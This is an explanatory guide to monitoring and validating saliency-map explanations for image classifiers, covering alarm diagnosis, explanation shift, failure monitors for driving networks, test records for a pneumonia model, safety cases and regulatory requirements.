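### Diagnosing an alarm

A change in the network, the software, the camera or the scenes can trigger an alarm. The quickest way to narrow down the cause is to rerun a fixed set of reference images and compare the outputs and maps with saved ones. If the maps differ by more than rounding error, something in the model or the pipeline has changed. If they match, the cause is in the new images.

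The tester should save every reference image twice, as the raw file and as the array that enters the network. If only the maps from the raw files change, the fault is in the preprocessing. When a planned update changes the network, its maps may rightly change too, so the tester has to measure their faithfulness again. *Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes metrics for comparing two versions of a model.

If the reference maps have not changed, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) suggests asking whether the shift began in the component itself or in a system that feeds it. It lists possible causes including poor data quality, deployment bugs, changes in user behaviour and the system's own actions. For a new camera, the best test is to photograph the same scenes with the old and new cameras, which separates the effect of the sensor from a change in the scenes.

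Next, the tester should check whether the network is making more mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that the overlap in the night slice averages 0.72 for correct predictions and 0.40 for wrong ones, both before and after the change. If accuracy fell from 94% to 69%, the average overlap would drop from 0.70 to 0.62, even though the maps in neither group had become less stable. The alarm would be real, but the drop in accuracy would have caused it.

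Comparing only correct predictions removes this effect. *COSE* (2023) applies a similar rule to single images, comparing the maps of an image and an altered copy only if the prediction stays the same. If the alteration is geometric, such as a flip, it reverses the change in the copy's map before comparing. The tester should report how many images the rule excludes and examine the wrong predictions separately.

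Confidence can shift deletion scores even among correct predictions. In this invented example, the maps are equally good by day and at night, but the network is less confident at night:

| Share deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Night | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The smaller area makes the night maps look better, only because the curve starts lower. In both slices, deleting a quarter of the image removes half of the probability that deletion can remove. With $A$ for the area and $p_0$ and $p_K$ for the first and last probabilities, the corrected score is

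$$\frac{A - p_K}{p_0 - p_K},$$

which is 0.31 in both rows. This ratio becomes erratic when the two probabilities are close together. Comparing images of similar confidence, for example all those between 0.8 and 0.9, is safer when there are enough of them.

Localisation scores need a similar correction. If a new scanner finds smaller tumours, the share of saliency inside the marked region will fall even for random maps. The tester should compare each data slice's score with its own chance level before attributing a drop to the explanation method.

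### How far metrics move between natural and medical images

The broadest recent comparison across domains is *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues. They applied 11 methods to ImageNet photographs and ten sets of small medical images, using a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the image half of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. They ranked the methods on six metrics, computed only on correctly classified images, and averaged the ranks. They found that no method was best everywhere.

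Their single scores give good evidence that explanation quality varies with the domain. In insertion tests on the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the highest score of the 11 methods on ImageNet (0.63) but the lowest on two of the three sets of CT images. SmoothGrad's sensitivity to small changes in the image, where lower is better, was 0.77 on ImageNet, 0.85 on tissue slides and 0.10 on retinal scans. Testing either method only on photographs would have given the wrong expectations for medical images.

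The average ranks are much less dependable. Three of the domains contain a single dataset, so the main table and the full results in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* should agree on them. For the ResNet-50, they name different winners in all three:

| Images | Best average rank, main table | Best average rank, supplement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM (2.67) | Guided Backpropagation (3.83) |
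| Skin | Guided Backpropagation (4.17) | Occlusion (3.83) |
| Breast ultrasound | Gradient (3.83) | Occlusion (3.83) |

Kowsar and colleagues use the ranks in the main table to recommend a method for each network and domain. Until someone explains the discrepancy, any method they recommend needs testing before use. Two of the six metrics also have identical values throughout the supplement, so the average counts the same measurement twice.

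Some methods score too close together to rank. On the ultrasound set, five methods have insertion scores between 0.855 and 0.880. With only 156 test images and a standard deviation of 0.15, three standard errors are about 0.04, which is wider than that range. Comparing the methods image by image could reveal smaller differences, but the published averages aren't enough to tell whether any exist.

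The benchmark also concludes that stability varies much more between methods than faithfulness does, partly because infidelity hardly varied. However, the researchers rescaled every map to between 0 and 1 before computing the metrics. Infidelity is not meaningful for rescaled maps, so its narrow range may be a result of the rescaling.

Occlusion's sensitivity on ImageNet was exactly zero for the ResNet-50, a perfect score. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to its deterministic sliding window, but a deterministic method's output still changes when the image changes, and the same window gave 0.47 on the transformer. A tester should investigate a perfect score as readily as a bad one, since blank maps or a bug in the code may have produced it.

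Raw deletion scores are not comparable across the datasets either. They ranged from 0.03 to 0.09 on blood cells and from 0.41 to 0.92 on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound network evidently stayed confident after most of the image was removed, so its higher scores reflect the network more than the maps.

Finally, the networks changed along with the images. The ResNet-50 had different weights for each medical dataset, and the transformer for the medical images was a different model, MedViT-Base, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of the domain from that of the network. Tracking one deployed network across its slices avoids this problem. The medical study by Repetto and colleagues came closer to that design by corrupting images, and the effect of the corruptions also depended on the network.

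### Explanation shift

The metrics so far need extra runs of the network or regions marked by people. Another approach looks for a change in the distribution of the explanations themselves. *Explanation Shift* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. Compute explanations for reference data and for new data with the same model.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups of explanations apart.
3. Test it on explanations it has not seen, and measure the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing.
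4. Treat an AUC clearly different from 0.5 as a sign that the model behaves differently on the new data.

Nearly all the evidence comes from tabular data and Shapley values. Shapley values add up to the model's output minus a fixed reference value, so two inputs with different outputs can't have identical explanations, but two inputs with the same output can have different ones. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis by Mougan, gives the example $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. At first $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and then the two ranges swap. The explanations change, but the distribution of outputs stays the same, so monitoring the outputs can't detect the swap.

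Monitoring the inputs would have easily caught this swap. An earlier paper, *Explanation Shift* (2022), gives an example in which simple input monitoring fails. The model predicts the product of two features, and in the new data only the relationship between the features changes. A statistical test of each feature separately misses the shift, while a test of the SHAP values detects it. A test of both features together could also have detected it.

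If the model and pipeline are fixed and the random seed has no effect, an explanation depends only on the input, so the distribution of explanations can change only if the distribution of inputs changes. Tracking explanations may still reduce false alarms by filtering out changes that the model ignores, such as a new sky colour. It can't detect concept shift, in which the correct answers change for the same inputs, and the thesis acknowledges this limit.

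It is uncertain whether this approach extends to images, and Mougan leaves the question open. The argument that a changed output implies a changed explanation requires scores that add up to the output. Grad-CAM scores do not, and scaling every map to the same range removes this property from methods that have it. A classifier trained on whole maps may also detect changes in the photographs that have nothing to do with the network, since methods such as Guided Backpropagation reproduce the outlines of the scene. To check for this, the tester can train a second classifier on the output of an edge detector. If it separates the old and new images equally well, the saliency maps have added nothing to the comparison.

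*FMMO* (2026) combines the approaches by tracking explanation stability together with an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence. Its example again uses tabular data, in which people's ages drifted subtly and a test of age alone missed the change. According to the paper, none of its monitors is adequate alone, which is a sensible position for image systems too.

### Do saliency maps catch faults that other monitors miss?

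Direct comparisons on images are few. The most informative ones use a driving simulator and a network that steers a car from camera images.

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes et al., 2022) builds a run-time monitor from saliency maps. For every frame, the monitor computes a SmoothGrad map and reduces it to one number, such as the average score, the change since the previous frame, or the error of a second network trained to reproduce normal maps. It warns the driver if the highest value in a short window exceeds a threshold, which is set to allow 5% of windows from normal driving in sunshine to exceed it.

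The researchers compared their saliency monitors with SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which monitors the camera images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images and reconstructs unfamiliar scenes poorly. About a third of the 349 failures in the test came from bad weather or darkness, and the rest came from steering networks deliberately trained badly. The best saliency monitors predicted at least 96% of the failures on average, compared with 86% for SelfOracle, and had fewer false alarms.

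*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) repeated the comparison on 265 failures and corrected the window lengths, which had not accounted for differences in frame rate. It also added an ensemble of five steering networks that raises an alarm when their predictions diverge. The table gives the $F_3$ score out of 100, which combines the share of failures predicted with the share of alarms that were correct and weights the first much more heavily.

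| Cause of failure | Saliency maps | Camera images | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 66 | 92 | 87 |
| Milder weather | 47 | 76 | 89 |
| Badly trained network | 84 | 57 | 93 |
| Average | 66 | 75 | 90 |

The saliency monitor no longer had an advantage in bad weather, but it still had one with badly trained networks. This makes sense because those networks drove in ordinary sunshine, where the camera images looked familiar. Saliency maps can therefore catch faults that input monitoring misses. But the ensemble did better in all three conditions, and 78% of its alarms were correct, compared with 24% for the saliency monitor.

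The comparison covers only one type of steering network in one simulator. Grewal and colleagues also chose each monitor's threshold by its results on these same failures, which inflates all the scores. The ensemble seems to have consisted of healthy networks that processed recorded frames. When a badly trained network was driving, the ensemble may have reacted to the car's unusual position on the road rather than to the network's fault.

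Even the saliency monitor's successes don't show that its maps marked the right regions. One of its best scores is the average change between consecutive maps. With $N$ pixels, and as Stocco and colleagues write the formula,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(M_i^{(t)} - M_i^{(t-1)}\big) = \bar M^{(t)} - \bar M^{(t-1)},$$

so it measures only the change in overall brightness. If the bright region moved from the road to the sky and kept its scores, the result would be zero. The software may take absolute values, since the method for setting the threshold requires positive numbers, but the published formula ignores location.

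Output monitors also have weaknesses that depend on the operating condition. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested whether a prediction that changes when the image is slightly altered is likely to be wrong. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this consistency check detected errors with an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.815 for the network's ordinary confidence. Consistency beat one measure of confidence, the margin between the top two classes, on noisy images but not on blurred ones. A detector that combined the signals lost nearly all of its gain on noisy images when it was trained only on clean ones. To benefit from combining monitors, a team therefore needs labelled examples of the conditions it expects.

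The operating conditions can also serve as a monitor by themselves. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, group images by weather, scene, time of day and contrast, and learn rules that link each group to the errors of an object detector. Each group has an error rate $\gamma$ with a margin for sampling error. For $n$ images and 95% confidence, the margin is about

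$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{n}}.$$

With 400 images and an error rate of 5% (invented numbers), the 95% margin of error is 2.1 percentage points. The rules describe in plain words when the detector is unreliable, and they require no saliency map. On the driving data that Salvi and colleagues tested, their monitor improved safety more than existing monitors while keeping the system available. But it can react only to conditions that someone records, so it would miss a fault that appears in every kind of weather.

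Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging any such monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, because a model can be right on unfamiliar images and wrong on familiar ones. By that standard, saliency maps are not the first choice. A stronger reason to track them is that people see them. If a doctor uses a map to decide where to look, its quality matters at every site, even if another monitor is better at predicting wrong diagnoses.

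### Run-time cost and sampling

Grewal and colleagues timed each monitor on an ordinary processor. The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and SelfOracle took 12.8. The saliency monitor was 105 times slower than the ensembles, taking at least a quarter of a second per image. A camera that delivers 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, so this monitor could not keep up without faster hardware or a faster explanation method.

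Tracking the full set of metrics takes even more computation. As an invented example, suppose that one SmoothGrad map takes 50 passes through the network, the stability test repeats the map for ten noisy copies of the image, and the deletion and insertion curves take 50 passes each. That makes 650 passes per image, or 3.25 seconds at 5 milliseconds per pass. Computing the metrics for 20 slices of 100 images would take less than two hours, but computing them for every frame that one camera records in a day at 30 frames per second would take about 97 days.

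The metrics should be computed on a schedule, using a sample of saved images. The sample should contain a fixed number of randomly chosen images from each operating condition, so that common conditions don't dominate it. To estimate an average for the whole system, the tester then weights each condition by how often it occurs in operation. Images that users have complained about should be examined separately, because adding them to the sample would make the maps look worse than they usually are.

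Rare slices also take time to fill. A site that sends two images a day needs 50 days to supply 100, and a fault could go unnoticed for most of that period. The tester can check such a slice earlier with wider limits, or collect images from the site before the system starts work there. Before a planned change of sensor or model, the tester can run the saved reference images and a set of paired photographs without waiting for new data.

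## Recording the results and using them in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an artefact such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For a network that detects pneumonia, a claim might be that the hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray doesn't affect the diagnosis. The evidence could be the network's predictions with and without the tag, and the argument would explain why the tested X-rays are representative of those the hospital will take.

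A saliency test can serve as evidence only if a reviewer can repeat it and see which claim it supports. Two existing formats cover part of what the reviewer needs.

### Saliency cards and the reporting checklist

A saliency card summarises what researchers know about one explanation method. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Cards*, reviewed 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 evaluations, and chose ten attributes in three groups:

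- Methodology covers whether the method always returns the same map, how much it depends on the user's settings, whether it needs access to the inside of the model, how much computation it takes, and how easily a non-specialist can understand what the scores mean.
- Sensitivity covers whether the map responds correctly to changes in the image, the target class and the weights.
- Perceptibility covers whether the map leaves out unnecessary pixels, and whether what a viewer sees matches the scores.

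Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people. Eight had used saliency methods, and all of them had chosen methods by popularity. With the cards, they chose by what their work required, and their requirements conflicted. A computational biologist wanted maps with few marked features because colleagues had to check each feature, while a developer of saliency methods wanted to see every relevant feature. The ninth person, a radiologist, worried that a software vendor might leave an important setting at its default. Boggust and colleagues give the example of Integrated Gradients. Its usual baseline is black, so it would give a score of zero to the black pixels that can indicate a fracture in an X-ray.

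The interviews show that people found the cards useful for choosing a method, but they do not show that the chosen methods produced better maps. A card describes a method in general, whereas test results depend on the network. For example, Guided Backpropagation barely depends on the upper layers of VGG-16, but on EfficientDet-D0 it is identical to the ordinary gradient. A card can therefore narrow the choice of methods, but the tester still has to test the chosen one on the actual network.

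The checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 is for individual studies. It asks for:

1. the model and the exact output that the map explains;
2. the unit that receives a score, such as a pixel or a segment, and any processing before display;
3. the baseline image;
4. what replaces a missing feature;
5. the path or sampling scheme;
6. the mathematical properties that the method does and doesn't guarantee;
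7. the number of samples or steps, the seeds and the approximation error;
8. the result of at least one randomisation check;
9. at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric;
10. the known failure modes that may apply.

The sample report for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 fits into one paragraph. The maps explain the logit of the predicted class, using a heavily blurred copy of the image as the baseline and 200 steps, which gives an error below 1% relative to 2,000 steps. They pass the cascading weight randomisation test. Their max-sensitivity is 0.18 at a radius of 0.02, and the area under the insertion curve is 0.74.

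A reviewer could nearly recompute the maps from this description, but couldn't judge the results, because the sample omits the number of images, the spread of the scores, the score of a random map and the limit for a pass. It also omits whether the maps keep their signs. Item 2 requires this detail, which can determine the outcome of a randomisation test. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not as a standard that the research community has ratified.

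### A filled-in test record

The following record adds the missing entries. All values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Doctors at hospital A see the map beside each pneumonia prediction |
| Claim | The marked regions matter more to the prediction than random regions do, and faint noise barely moves them |
| Model | Version 2.3, a ResNet-50; checksum of the weights file: 9f3c |
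| Software | Container 41, with fixed versions of all libraries and the preprocessing code |
| Images | 400 held-out X-rays, one per patient, all correctly classified as pneumonia; file list attached |
| Target | Logit for "pneumonia" |
| Map | Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer, 7 × 7 cells, bilinear enlargement |
| Baseline image | None for the map; a blurred copy (σ = 20 pixels) as the fill in the faithfulness test |
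| Normalisation | Negative scores set to zero, then division by the highest score |
| Seeds | 11 for random regions, 12 for image noise, 13 for random weights |
| Faithfulness test | Blur the top 10% of pixels, then blur an area of the same shape in a random place; compare how often the prediction changes |
| Stability test | Add noise of 1% of the pixel range; measure the overlap of the top 10% of pixels |
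| Dependence test | Randomise the final layer; measure the rank correlation with the original map |

The tester saved these settings and the limits on 2 March and ran the tests on 9 March. A result passes only if its whole 95% interval meets the limit.

| Test | Limit | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, difference in percentage points | At least 25 | 34 (29 to 39) | Pass |
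| Stability, overlap | At least 0.65 | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.63) | Fail |
| Dependence, rank correlation | At most 0.50 | 0.21 (0.18 to 0.24) | Pass |

The record also has to list failures and exclusions. Twelve of the 400 maps were empty. Under a rule the tester had saved with the limits, empty maps count as having no effect in the faithfulness test and no overlap in the stability test, and they are left out of the dependence test. The stability test also excludes nine noisy copies because the network's prediction changed. Without these entries, a pipeline that often returns no map could look better than one that always returns an imperfect map.

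The faithfulness interval has to take into account that both blurs use the same images. In $b = 148$ images, only the blur over the marked region changed the prediction. In $c = 12$, only the blur over the random region did, and in 24 both did. With $n = 400$, the difference and its approximate interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.34 \pm 0.05.$$

These maps failed the stability test, so the doctors at hospital A should not see them. Engineers could still use the maps to find suspicious regions, provided they test each region by removing it.

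The tester has to fix the limits beforehand because changing the settings can improve almost any result. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), a position paper, warns that people can adjust an evaluation's parameters until it gives the result they want. In this record, the tester could measure the overlap of the top 30% of pixels instead of the top 10%. Two random maps would then overlap by 0.30 on average instead of 0.10, so the score could rise above 0.65 with no improvement in the maps. A reviewer should ask for a dated copy of the limits and the results of every run, including abandoned ones. If the tester has a good reason to change a limit, they have to run the new test on new images.

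### When to run the tests again

A record applies only to the configuration it describes. How much the tester has to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning or conversion to lower numerical precision | All tests |
| New preprocessing or explanation software | The saved reference images first, then all tests if any map differs by more than rounding error |
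| New scanner, site or group of patients | Faithfulness and stability on new images, with the limits for that slice |
| New layer, baseline image or normalisation | All tests, because this is a new pipeline |
| New use or audience | A check of whether the old claims and limits suit the new use, then any missing tests |

An alarm in routine tracking should also lead to a new test. Lee and colleagues point out that an outside supplier may update its model without notice. An operator who can't see the version number can run the saved reference images through the model every day to detect such an update, although identical outputs on a few images don't prove that the model is unchanged.

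### Why a heatmap cannot supply a causal chain

Even a perfect test record may be the wrong kind of evidence for a claim. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for self-driving cars. It draws on four publications: AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on the safety of machine learning; ISO 26262, on functional safety in road vehicles; ISO 21448, on hazards that can arise when a system works as designed but its design is insufficient; and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles.

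From these they derived 19 criteria for evidence at seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating accidents. They then judged whether each kind of explanation could satisfy each criterion:

| Kind of explanation | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual example | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
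| Written reasoning by the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A structural causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and equations for the size of each effect. Grad-CAM had the most failures, and Priyadershi and colleagues consider it admissible only for verifying a finished model.

Priyadershi and colleagues base their main argument on a passage in ISO/PAS 8800, in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in an AI component, causing an error that can spread through the system. They turn this into the criterion that an explanation must contain a directed path from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour. For example, fog might hide a pedestrian's outline, causing the network to miss the pedestrian and the car to fail to brake. A heatmap of the camera image can mark the pedestrian's legs, but it doesn't represent the fog, the brakes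 or any directed links between them. A more faithful heatmap would have more accurate scores but would still lack these links.

This part of the argument is convincing because it follows from what a heatmap is. It also applies to a map that passes every test of dependence, stability and faithfulness.

Priyadershi and colleagues also make a more debatable claim, that Grad-CAM and SHAP belong on the level of association in Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. The hierarchy separates association (what occurs together) from intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). But Sarpong and Commey describe one common version of SHAP as a hard intervention on the model's input, because it replaces features with reference values. The faithfulness test in the record above is also an intervention, since the tester blurs a region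 and measures what the network does.

Such a test can therefore support one link in the chain, from an image region to the network's output. It provides no evidence for the link from the weather to the image or the link from the network's error to the car's behaviour. Blurring a pedestrian also differs from driving in fog, so the link the test supports needs evidence from images taken in real fog before it can be included in this chain.

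### How much weight the scores can bear

The scores depend on how one reads the standards. Where a standard requires causal evidence, Priyadershi and colleagues take that to mean evidence about interventions. An engineer might also take it to mean a well-reasoned account of how a failure develops, and a heatmap could support one step of that account. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would produce criteria that favour particular methods less.

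They also did the scoring themselves. At each stage, they gave a method two points for each criterion it satisfied and one for each it partly satisfied. They then divided the lead of the best causal method over the best other method by the maximum score. At the hazard stage, the causal model had 8 of 8 points and the best other method had 3, a lead of 62.5%. The lead was 50% for both data management and accident investigation. They call causal methods necessary wherever the lead is at least 30%.

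Changing any single score by one step would not change any of these three verdicts, but two such changes could overturn the verdict on data management or the one on accident investigation. In data management, the lead would fall from 3 of 6 points to 1, or 17% of the maximum. In accident investigation, it would fall from 4 of 8 points to 2, or 25%. Two outside raters could easily differ from the authors by that much. Priyadershi and colleagues plan to have two or three outsiders repeat the scoring without seeing the original scores, and have committed to downgrading any verdict the outsiders contest. All four authors work for NVIDIA, which also supplied the driving model and the data for their experiment.

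The most important limitation is that the scores reflect the type of output, not its quality. A causal graph with wrong arrows still satisfies the criterion for a directed path. This mattered in practice in the experiment, which covered 1,996 driving clips with seven kinds of disturbance, such as rain, motion blur and changes in brightness. At the strictest statistical setting, the fitted causal graph connected only three of the seven to errors in the car's planned path, although a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven. Inferring the cause of an error from its later effects gave the right answer 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time.

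The 14 failures recorded for Grad-CAM are based on reasoning alone, because it could not be applied to this driving model. The paper also allows using such methods to screen for possible triggers for further tests, as long as the safety case doesn't use them as its main causal evidence.

For the pneumonia network, a heatmap might lead an engineer to suspect that the hospital tag affects the prediction. A claim that the tag has no effect should then be supported by tests that add and remove it. If adding the tag to 500 suitable X-rays in a hypothetical test never changes the prediction, the 95% upper limit for the rate of such changes is about 3/500, or 0.6%. Heatmaps that leave the tag unmarked can't provide such a limit. The record of the heatmap tests is still useful for the narrower claim that doctors or engineers can rely on the maps for a stated purpose.

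### What regulators and standards ask for

The most detailed material on testing explanations comes from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scorecard for explanations in medical devices. The scorecard describes the method, its context of use, its limitations and its validation, and reports measurements on four criteria. Consistency corresponds to stability, plausibility is agreement with what experts marked, fidelity corresponds to faithfulness, and usefulness is the effect on a doctor's performance.

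The journal version, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), requires this order so that only explanations that have passed the first three criteria reach the expensive studies with doctors. But the order can also reject useful maps. The paper describes an explanation that correctly reveals a classifier's reliance on patient information in the background. Such a map has high fidelity but low plausibility, so the second step would reject it before anyone measured its fidelity. That may be reasonable for maps meant for doctors, but a developer looking for faults needs these maps.

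The researchers tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. When the radiation dose or the rotation of the image changed, the heatmaps varied noticeably while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. The fidelity analysis is less convincing in one example, where removing the highest-scoring region left the prediction unchanged but altered the heatmap considerably. The researchers took this as a sign of higher fidelity, but in a deletion test an unchanged prediction would count against the map, unless another region provides the same evidence.

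The framework suggests metrics such as SSIM but doesn't require any, and it explicitly sets no threshold. Developers have to define and justify their own for each task and type of image. The paper also states that it doesn't represent FDA policy, so a device maker can't cite it as an official requirement.

According to Priyadershi and colleagues, an annex of ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property and lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among the possible techniques. They note that the safety standards describe required outcomes but don't prescribe methods, and they cite no metric or threshold for saliency maps from any of the four publications. A carmaker therefore has to justify its own metric and threshold.

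Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent and interpretable, according to Seth and Sankarapu. The article sets no metric or threshold for explanations, and they argue that compliance will be difficult to ensure without standard metrics. A regulatory filing should at least name the explanation method, as Elangovan and Ting urge.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

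| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, biometrics and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Other transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but they concern things like chatbots and deepfakes, not the explanation of a diagnosis. A pneumonia network that is high-risk because it is a medical device falls under the later date in the table. If the device is on the market before that date, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the network could be such a change, so the version history in the test record may help determine which rules apply.

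The postponement gives the European standards bodies time to publish harmonised standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a developer who follows these standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The standards may eventually include more detail on how to test explanations. However, Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Developers who wait for an official threshold may have little time to collect images and run the tests, so it is safer to set and justify their own limits now.
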